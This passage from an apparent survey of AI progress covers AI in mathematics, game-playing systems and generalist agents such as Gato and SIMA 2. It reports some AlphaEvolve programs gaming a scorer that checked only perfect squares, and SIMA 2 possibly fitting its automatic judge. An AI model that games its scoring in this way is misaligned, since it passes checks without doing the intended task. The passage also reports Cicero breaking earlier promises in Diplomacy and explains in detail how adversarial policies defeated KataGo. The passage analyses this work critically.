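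Specialists disputed how new this was. The new routines also avoided branches, points at which the processor must predict which instruction comes next. Programmers already knew that trick, so it is unclear how much of the 70% was due to AlphaDev. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, reported that GPT-4 suggested deleting the same instruction when he showed it the original three-number program. Cassio Neri soon published a rival routine in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. The LLVM developers' decision to adopt AlphaDev's code is evidence that it was useful, but the episode is a poor example of a machine finding something that human programmers could not.

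### Programs that a language model proposes

FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, searches for programs using a language model instead of a game. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. A scorer runs the new program, discards it if it breaks the rules, and otherwise keeps it with its score. High-scoring programs are more likely to appear in later prompts. The search can therefore succeed even if nearly all of the model's programs fail.

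The best-known result concerns cap sets. Take the points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three lie on a line, which here means that no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512. The largest known before had 496.

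A computer can confirm this almost instantly. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so it needs to test only the 130,816 pairs among the 512 points. FunSearch has not solved the cap set problem, although Chen and Jiang (2026) credit it with doing so in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. Nobody has shown that 512 is the maximum in eight dimensions. The wider problem is how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth factor per dimension from about 2.218 to 2.220, but the best upper bound is about 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

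FunSearch outputs a program that builds the cap set, so mathematicians can read the code to see how it works. On a related problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in one program and used it to narrow the next search.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48th multiplication

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended FunSearch's approach from evolving a single function to being able to rewrite a whole program. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts thirteen mathematical problems on which it succeeded, compared with FunSearch's four. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also improved the efficiency of its data centres, chip design and AI training. Those claims are hard for outsiders to check, and at first nobody outside Google could use the system. Other researchers have since built open versions. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*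 (2026) uses one to study how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

AlphaEvolve, a general-purpose system, went further in matrix multiplication than the specialised AlphaTensor. *AlphaEvolve* lists improved methods for 14 matrix sizes, including one that multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications. That method is not limited to modulo 2 arithmetic, but its coefficients are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1.

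No one seriously doubted that the recipe was correct, but its novelty needed closer study. Shmuel Winograd had published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968. His method relies on a × b equalling b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be applied to blocks as Strassen's can. Igor Kaporin published a closer precedent in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve, which he found with a conventional numerical method. Dumas and colleagues describe his result as similar to AlphaEvolve's.

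They also rewrote AlphaEvolve's recipe in different coordinates, which gave an equivalent version that uses only fractions instead of complex numbers. This version works for ordinary numbers but not modulo 2, because it divides by 2, which equals 0 in that arithmetic. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026), by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, independently confirmed the conversion. According to Dumas and colleagues, it also asserts that Kaporin's recipe belongs to a different family and can't be rewritten without complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's recipe therefore seems to be new, though it was not the first of its kind.

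The new method's practical value is doubtful so far. Dumas and colleagues estimate that their best version takes about 7n^2.7925 operations for matrices with n rows, ignoring smaller terms. A 2017 refinement of Strassen's method takes about 5n^2.8074. The new method is faster only when n^0.0149 is greater than 7/5, which requires more than six billion rows. Further work may reduce the 7, but saving one multiplication is unlikely to speed up ordinary software.

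An automatic scorer can also reward programs that do less than researchers intend. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number n, but scored it only on perfect squares such as 9 and 16. It found the best solution for every perfect square, but some of its programs did so without capturing the principle behind the solution. The example the researchers plotted was optimal for only some of the other numbers.

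### Mathematics in 2026

Language models have since moved from finding constructions to answering research-level questions and writing full proofs. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, whose answers a program can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

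The two percentages come from different sets of problems, but corrections can't explain most of such a large rise. The corrections do show that even an exact checker will misgrade answers if its answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of the problems, which is a reason to want confirmation on questions the company has never seen.

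FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems have known answers, so solving all of them would add nothing to mathematics. Epoch AI keeps a separate collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of questions that mathematicians have not solved, and a correct answer to any of these would be a discovery.

OpenAI claims discoveries on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

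Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small, trusted program check every logical step. Those proofs should be correct, but somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other manuscripts have no such check, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web. One day after publication, outside mathematicians had not had time to review such a large collection.

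Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth proving. It would accept a proof of a result that another mathematician published decades ago, just as algebra confirmed AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm but didn't reveal Kaporin's paper. Specialists who know the literature have to judge novelty and value, and reviewing 722 manuscripts will take them some time.

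## Board games and video games

By the end of 2021, programs had beaten top human players at chess, Go and StarCraft. DeepMind's MuZero surpassed the best people at chess, shogi and Go without knowing the rules at the start, and its Agent57 scored above the human average on all 57 Atari games in a standard set, according to AI Impacts. Some programs also found strategies that people had overlooked. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time.

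Nearly all of these games are purely competitive, and in most of them little or nothing is hidden from the players. The systems of 2022 and 2023 played games with dozens of hidden pieces and games in which players bargain in English. They also played in an open-ended world where reaching the goal takes thousands of actions.

### Stratego and hidden pieces

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The best poker programs used methods that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they could not handle Stratego.

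Hidden information also changes what a good move is. Advancing a weak piece as if it were strong fools an opponent only if the player often advances strong pieces too. A good player therefore needs the right mixture of moves. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability for each option, which breaks even on average against any opponent.

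Ordinary self-play can circle around this mixture without settling on it. If both copies favour rock, training pushes them towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program of 2022, damps the cycle by changing the reward for each action:

adjusted reward = reward − η log(p(action) / p_ref(action))

This is the same kind of penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting model, but here it keeps the strategy close to a reference strategy, p_ref, and η sets its strength. Each player receives the opponent's penalty as a bonus, so one side's gain is still the other's loss. Training on the adjusted reward settles on a strategy, which becomes the new reference for the next round, and each round moves closer to an equilibrium. Once trained, DeepNash takes its moves directly from its network, without searching ahead.

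DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, won 84% of its games against expert players on the online platform Gravon and ranked in the top three both for 2022 and for all time. DeepMind (2022) prematurely announced that Stratego "has now been mastered". The best human players were still ahead, according to Sokota and colleagues.

Their own program, Ataraxos, has a much better claim. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Counting draws as half, it scored 85%, close to DeepNash's 84% but against a far stronger opponent. If the players were equally good, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn. This calculation assumes the games were independent, but they weren't, because Niemeijer could adjust his tactics over the three weeks. Ataraxos could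 not adjust to him, which makes its margin more impressive.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before it moves. One network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move against many such predictions, up to 40 moves ahead. It then raises the probability of the moves that did best and picks a move at random using the new probabilities. It took 1.26 seconds per move on average. Its reinforcement learning used about a 500th as much computation as DeepNash's, so the improvement did not come from using more computation in training.

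Self-play has also worked in faster games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a week on four graphics chips to play an online war game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 (74%) and the other by 32 to 18 (64%).

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously. A player's units can support another player's, so allies are valuable, but players don't have to keep their promises.

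Self-play is not enough for a game like Diplomacy, because copies of a program can settle on conventions that human partners do not share. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe an earlier self-play program that was superhuman in the two-player version but did poorly in games with several people, even when players could not exchange messages.

Meta's Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, combines a planner with a language model. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do, then chooses Cicero's moves. Its networks were trained by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. The language model was pretrained on internet text and fine-tuned on messages from about 40,000 online games. It receives the planned moves for Cicero and the recipient, and writes a message to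 fit them. For example, a plan to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help might produce a request for support there. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical or strategically poor.

Linking Cicero's messages to its plan improved them. Experts judged unfiltered messages for 126 situations and found 87% of Cicero's consistent with the state of the game, compared with 62% for a language model that saw neither the board nor the plan. For consistency with the plan, the figures were 93% and 76%.

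Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The result shows that it was a strong player in that league, but not whether its strength came from its negotiating or its planning.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's skill at strategy from its skill at negotiation. They ran 24 games in which people filled two to four seats and copies of Cicero filled the rest. Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they intended to make, so the researchers could see whether messages changed their plans. Cicero was the better strategist. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good, but it won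 20. Playing as Austria, for instance, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

Cicero was less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. It also seemed to break commitments less often. The researchers' software flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, but only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough.

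Meta designed Cicero to be fairly honest, in that it bases each message on the moves it is planning at that moment. But it recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so it can break a promise that matched its plan a few minutes earlier, and its ally may see this as little different from a lie.

Human players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. They knew there was a bot in the game and became good at spotting it, so the difference may reflect distrust of machines more than anything in the messages. By their own account, they also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of those to people.

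In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played one another. Three had some ability to send messages and four had none. Compared with random messages, the most useful kind gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which could easily be chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's messages therefore did little to help it against copies of itself. They may matter more against people, who might not ally with a silent player, but the evidence suggests that Cicero won mainly through its planning.

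### Three ways to play Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe, and find a diamond underground. Random play almost never gets that far, so a program rewarded only for getting a diamond gets almost no reward to learn from.

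Three systems made progress on Minecraft in 2022 and 2023, with very different kinds of help:

| System | Main source of skill | What it received | How it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Videos of people playing | Screen images | Mouse and keyboard |
| DreamerV3 | Its own trial and error | Screen images and a list of its items | Simplified commands |
| Voyager | GPT-4's existing knowledge | Text descriptions | Programs in JavaScript |

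OpenAI's VPT learned to play Minecraft by imitating online videos, which don't record the keys players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to infer players' actions from changes on screen, using a small set of recordings that included the key presses. They then used the network to label a huge number of online videos. VPT learned from these labelled videos and improved further through reinforcement learning. It was the first program reported to craft diamond tools, which takes a skilled person upwards of 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at VPT's rate of 20 per second.

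Baker and colleagues wrote that VPT could learn some tasks that were impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning. Seven months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds from scratch, without human examples.

DreamerV3 has three networks. The world model learns to predict what the program will see and what reward it will get after each action. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation in the long run, and the actor chooses actions. The actor practises mostly inside the world model, on imagined sequences of 16 steps, which lets the program learn more from each minute in the real game. Since 16 steps cover less than a second of Minecraft, the critic's estimate has to account for all later rewards.

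The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, though DreamerV3 trained afresh for each one. One difficulty was that some games give rewards of 1 and others give thousands. The developers compress large numbers with

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

so that a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9. A thousandfold difference shrinks to a tenfold one, while negative numbers keep their sign.

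DreamerV3 had no human examples, but it had other help. It got a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, such as the first log and the first stone pickaxe. Blocks broke faster than usual, and it could craft an item with one command, while VPT had to drag items around the crafting screen with a mouse. Hafner and colleagues also report how many of their trained agents ever found a diamond, a more lenient measure than the share of games in which they found one. DreamerV3 is impressive evidence that a program can discover a long chain of steps by itself, but its results aren't directly comparable with VPT's because the two played under different conditions.

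Voyager uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft without further training. According to *Voyager* (2023), GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program to do it, and revises the program in response to any error messages. Voyager saves working programs in a library for later use. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that Voyager receives text listing nearby blocks and its inventory instead of images, and controls the game through ready-made software commands. GPT-4's pretraining data also probably included many Minecraft guides. Voyager therefore demonstrates planning with prior knowledge, but it avoids the problems of seeing and moving that the other two systems had to solve.

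*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later system that learns a world model from recordings of human play, imitates the players, and then improves by reinforcement learning inside the model. Its developers compare it with VPT on the diamond task. Unlike DreamerV3, it needs human examples, but it can practise without playing the real game.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

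The contest between humans and computers at Go had seemed settled since 2017. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary played against it and learned from the results. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see its weights. It trained first against older, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

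The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked almost every time when KataGo did no search, but a simple ban on early passing stopped it completely. The researchers added the ban and trained a second adversary, which found a much deeper weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The same adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the ban on early passing:

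| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but it still lost most of its games with ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

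The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo, so the three can't be placed in a single order of strength. Ratings based on games against ordinary opponents would place KataGo far above the adversary and wrongly predict that KataGo would win their games.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who was the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way, and KataGo's developer has confirmed the weakness.

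### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions to start a small share of KataGo's self-play games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and the new version used a slight variation on the ring to win 47% of its games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced KataGo's usual network with a transformer, because the usual network processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might have had trouble recognising a large ring.

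| Defence | Newly trained adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The adversaries differ, so the table doesn't rank the defences precisely, but all three remained vulnerable even with far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. The transformer result suggests that the old network design did not cause the vulnerability. Self-play is a likelier cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly.

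Training helped against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries nearly every time. One new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. People can tell a novice how to avoid the ring in a few sentences, but KataGo did not reliably recognise new variations after training on many examples.

The KataGo results show that average strength and worst-case strength are different quantities. If q(o) is how often a program meets opponent o, and w(o) is how often it beats that opponent, then

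average strength = sum of q(o) × w(o) over all opponents

worst-case strength = the lowest w(o) of any opponent

If one opponent in a thousand knows the ring strategy and always wins with it, the program's average win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, but its worst-case win rate falls to zero. Once a weakness is public, more opponents will use it, so the average can fall further.

In theory, self-play in a two-player contest can reach an equilibrium strategy, which has no exploitable weakness. KataGo plays far better than any person but is still a long way from equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods like DeepNash's, which aim directly at an equilibrium, may hold up better. Ataraxos's 20 games against a champion who could look for weaknesses are some evidence of this, but an adversary that trains on huge numbers of games would be a much harder test.

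### Unfamiliar games in 2026

All the systems above except Voyager practised their game extensively before the test. People can often make sense of a new game within minutes. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, to test whether AI can do the same. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. The foundation says people can solve all of them.

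At the release, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and on 3 September the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each result used a different harness, the software around a model that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The harness used for the 99.9% result has features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

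The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models or measuring progress since March. The 99.9% may be closer to what a customer could achieve with the model and OpenAI's software together. Scores on the test showed almost no ability in March but were close to the maximum in one setting six months later.

Learning from one attempt to the next is a different skill. Epoch AI tests it with EBR-bench, in which models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and have the chance to learn from their mistakes. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, Epoch AI found little evidence that models improved with experience. A model can therefore work out a new game during play and still gain little from having played it before. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may be out of date.

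## One network trained on many tasks

DreamerV3's developers had to train a separate network for each task. Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, used one network with one set of weights to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Researchers call such a system a generalist agent. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) tested whether one network could learn a large number of tasks, and whether it could then learn more from a little extra data. Their evidence on the first question is much stronger than on the second.

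### From screens and motors to tokens

Gato is a transformer that predicts the next token, as a language model does, so its inputs and actions must first be converted into tokens. Text uses a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, numbered from 0. A program cuts each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, arranged in reading order. A button press is already a whole number. A joint torque, the turning force that a motor applies to a robot's joint, lies between −1 and 1. The program divides that range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0, and adds 32,000 to the bin number to get the token. A torque of 0.3 falls into bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.

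A recording of play then becomes one long sequence. For each moment, it contains the tokens for what the player observed, a separator, and the tokens for what the player did. In an Atari game, that means a screenful of patches, a separator and a button press, then the next screenful. Training adjusts Gato's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ m(l) × log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1))

Here s_l is the token at position l, p is the probability that Gato gave it, and the sum runs over every token in a batch of 512 sequences. The mask m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. A recorded button press adds 0.11 to the loss if Gato gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if Gato gave it 0.1. Gato uses images to choose actions, but image patches add nothing to the loss, so unlike DreamerV3's world model, it doesn't learn to predict the next screen.

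Gato receives no label for the task, and many tasks look alike at the start. A simulated robot arm, for example, has the same sensors and motors whether it should open a drawer or close a window. The researchers therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with an extract from another recording of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of the recording, where the goal is visible. In tests, they gave Gato a successful demonstration, and it continued with the same task, much as GPT-3 continues a list of questions and answers.

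Gato has 1.2 billion weights, less than 1% of GPT-3's 175 billion, because the researchers wanted it to be fast enough to send commands to a robot arm 20 times a second. It can take in only 1,024 tokens at once. A single image can use more than a hundred of them, so in some games its input covers only the last few moments.

### Reading the headline score

Reed and colleagues report that Gato reached more than 50% of the expert score on over 450 of 604 tasks, or about 75% of them. The experts were specialist AI agents, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind recorded their play, and Gato learned by imitating the better recordings. On this scale, 100% is the specialist's best sustained average and 0% is random play. A high score shows that Gato copied the specialist well, but the specialist itself may have been poor at the task.

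In DM Lab, a set of 3D environments for navigation and puzzles, the teacher was a single agent trained on 18 levels. DeepMind also ran it on 237 other levels, each of which keeps nearly the same map from one episode to the next. Gato could therefore do well on those levels by remembering a route.

The total of 604 should also probably be 595, which barely changes the percentage. The paper's list of training data has 596 control tasks and 8 datasets of text and images, but the datasets have no expert score, and one of the control tasks uses a real robot, while the headline is about simulated tasks. A bigger problem is that many of the tasks resemble each other. DM Lab accounts for 254 of them, and another 110 come from versions of the DM Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies to balance or move.

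| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Gato's average, as % of expert |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, following instructions on a grid | 46 | 93.2 |
| DM Lab | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | 45 | 87.0 |
| DM Control Suite, using exact positions | 30 | 63.6 |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, using images | 28 | 26.3 |

The 50% threshold hides these differences and doesn't distinguish a score of 51% from one of 99%. Gato passed 50% on 44 of the 45 Meta-World tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three.

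Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 Atari games. The researchers also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, which reached that level on 44. On the other seven, the teacher agents it imitated had scored below the human average, so the Atari-only network did about as well as imitation allowed.

Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap. That is plausible, but Atari games made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data, so it may also have needed more training on them. In either case, learning everything else at the same time hurt its performance on Atari games.

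### Tests of transfer

If joint training has a benefit to offset that drawback, it should appear when the network learns a new task. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million weights, on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with networks that had been pretrained on less varied data or not pretrained.

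| New task | Did pretraining on everything beat pretraining on similar tasks only? | Did pretraining on text and images alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Yes | No |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Yes, slightly | No, it did harm |
| Collecting apples in order in DM Lab | No | Yes |
| Atari boxing | No, and no pretraining at all seemed best | No |

The researchers think text-and-image data helped on the apple task because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural, and that boxing looks too different from everything else for pretraining to help. Across the four tasks, which are too few for a firm rule, most of the benefit came from pretraining on similar tasks. Pretraining on unrelated data helped on one, made no difference on two and hurt on one.

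Pretraining clearly helped Gato learn a new task with a robot arm. In the training data, the robot always stacked a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on some simulated demonstrations of stacking blue on green and 500 real ones, which people recorded in under three hours, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already been trained on stacking, and in a separate simulated test, the network that did best overall had been pretrained only on block stacking. This suggests that the games and text contributed little.

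All these gains required fine-tuning. Gato did not do significantly better with a demonstration of a new task in its prompt than without one. The researchers attribute this to the 1,024-token limit, because so little of a demonstration fits.

### Whether Gato was general

In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's creators, wrote on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" (quoted in O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*). By "the game" he meant the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. Besides bigger networks, he called in the same thread for research on problems such as giving models more memory.

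The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* described Gato as "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". This is literally wrong, because Gato is a single model with one set of weights, but it is closer to the truth as a description of Gato's abilities. Other critics compared Gato to a folder of all the specialist agents with a script that opens the right one. Such a folder would score 100% on the training tasks by definition, and Gato usually scored less. Gato would have an advantage over the folder if knowing many tasks helped it learn new ones faster, but in its transfer tests this happened mainly among similar tasks.

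De Freitas also had some evidence. Reed and colleagues trained networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion weights, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. They also tended to need fewer demonstrations to adapt to simulated block stacking. A bigger Gato would therefore probably have done better at the tasks it was trained on. The results are weaker evidence that it would have transferred what it learned between very different tasks, because Reed and colleagues compared sizes only on the training tasks and stacking.

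### Learning a new task within minutes

DeepMind's next attempt at a general agent was limited to a narrower world but tested the agent harder. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent trained by reinforcement learning in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has its own rules, so bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube, for example, may make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent often can't see the rules and has to experiment to find them.

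AdA gets several trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so any improvement comes from what it remembers. Training rewarded it across repeated trials of a huge variety of tasks, and an automatic filter kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. This taught the network how to learn a task from repeated trials. In its first trials it tries combinations of objects, and once it finds one that works, it repeats the solution more efficiently.

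Extra trials improved AdA's score on over 80% of 1,000 tasks that were new to it. The researchers also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to both AdA and human players. AdA improved about as quickly as the players, though they complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

These tasks were new, but the 1,000 came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they were in-distribution. AdA did worse in situations it had rarely met in training. For example, people could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand, but AdA could not. Gato could not learn from a prompt, but its copied skills covered many different worlds, while AdA's fast learning was limited to one kind.

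### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

Google DeepMind's SIMA project combines training in many virtual worlds with a language model. The first version, from March 2024, followed short written instructions such as "make a pile of rocks" by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. According to *One Agent, Many Environments*, it learned by imitating people in seven commercial video games and four research environments. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports early signs of transfer, but also many tasks that the agent still could not do.

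*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor to SIMA 1 based on a small Gemini model. The developers fine-tuned it on human play mixed with some of Gemini's original training data, then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. In the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players with the same time limits.

The developers also tested SIMA 2 on two games that were absent from its training: Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 types of task and SIMA 1 completed two, though this count doesn't show how often SIMA 2 succeeded at each. On a selection of tasks from the two games, people who had never played succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The developers believe SIMA 2 is approaching that level, but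 they warn against reading much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. People also stopped being beginners after two or three tasks.

Success in Minecraft may owe a lot to Gemini's pretraining, which probably included plenty of writing about the game. But that knowledge was of little use on its own. Without gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

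As with Gato, the new skills came with weaker performance on other tasks. SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on AIME mathematics problems and 20% lower on GPQA science questions. The developers call this a minor regression, but these are relative losses, so a model that had scored 80 on GPQA would drop to about 64.

SIMA 2 can also practise without human examples. One Gemini model sets it tasks, another watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trains on the results. At first it reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. The same kind of automatic judge gave both the training scores and the final scores, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the judge's scoring rather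 than playing better. A separate trial in which a person gave the instructions is better evidence. The improved agent built a shelter within an hour, getting further than the original SIMA 2. In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised only in computer-generated city scenes and improved on most tasks in natural landscapes as well.

### Other game agents of 2025 and 2026

Other developers have trained models on far more games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games, with software automatically extracting the players' actions. On unseen games, it succeeded up to 52% more often than models trained from scratch. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 25% to 38%.

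Software can infer which keys a player pressed when a video doesn't show them, as in VPT. *D2E* (2025) tested a general model for this task on recordings of Battlefield 6, a game it had not trained on. The model identified key presses with 63% accuracy, at least as well as a model trained for that game. Labelling someone else's play is easier than playing, but the labels could provide training data for games that have none.

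*Odysseus* (2026) trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning on just five levels of Super Mario Land and found signs of improvement on the game's other levels and on Super Mario Bros. The two games have much in common, so the result fits the pattern of Gato's transfer tests.

Agents still have difficulty finishing tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports tests in which the game paused while the model chose its next move, and each task allowed up to 100 actions. Even without time pressure, agents often got closer to the goal but did not reach it.

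## Robots

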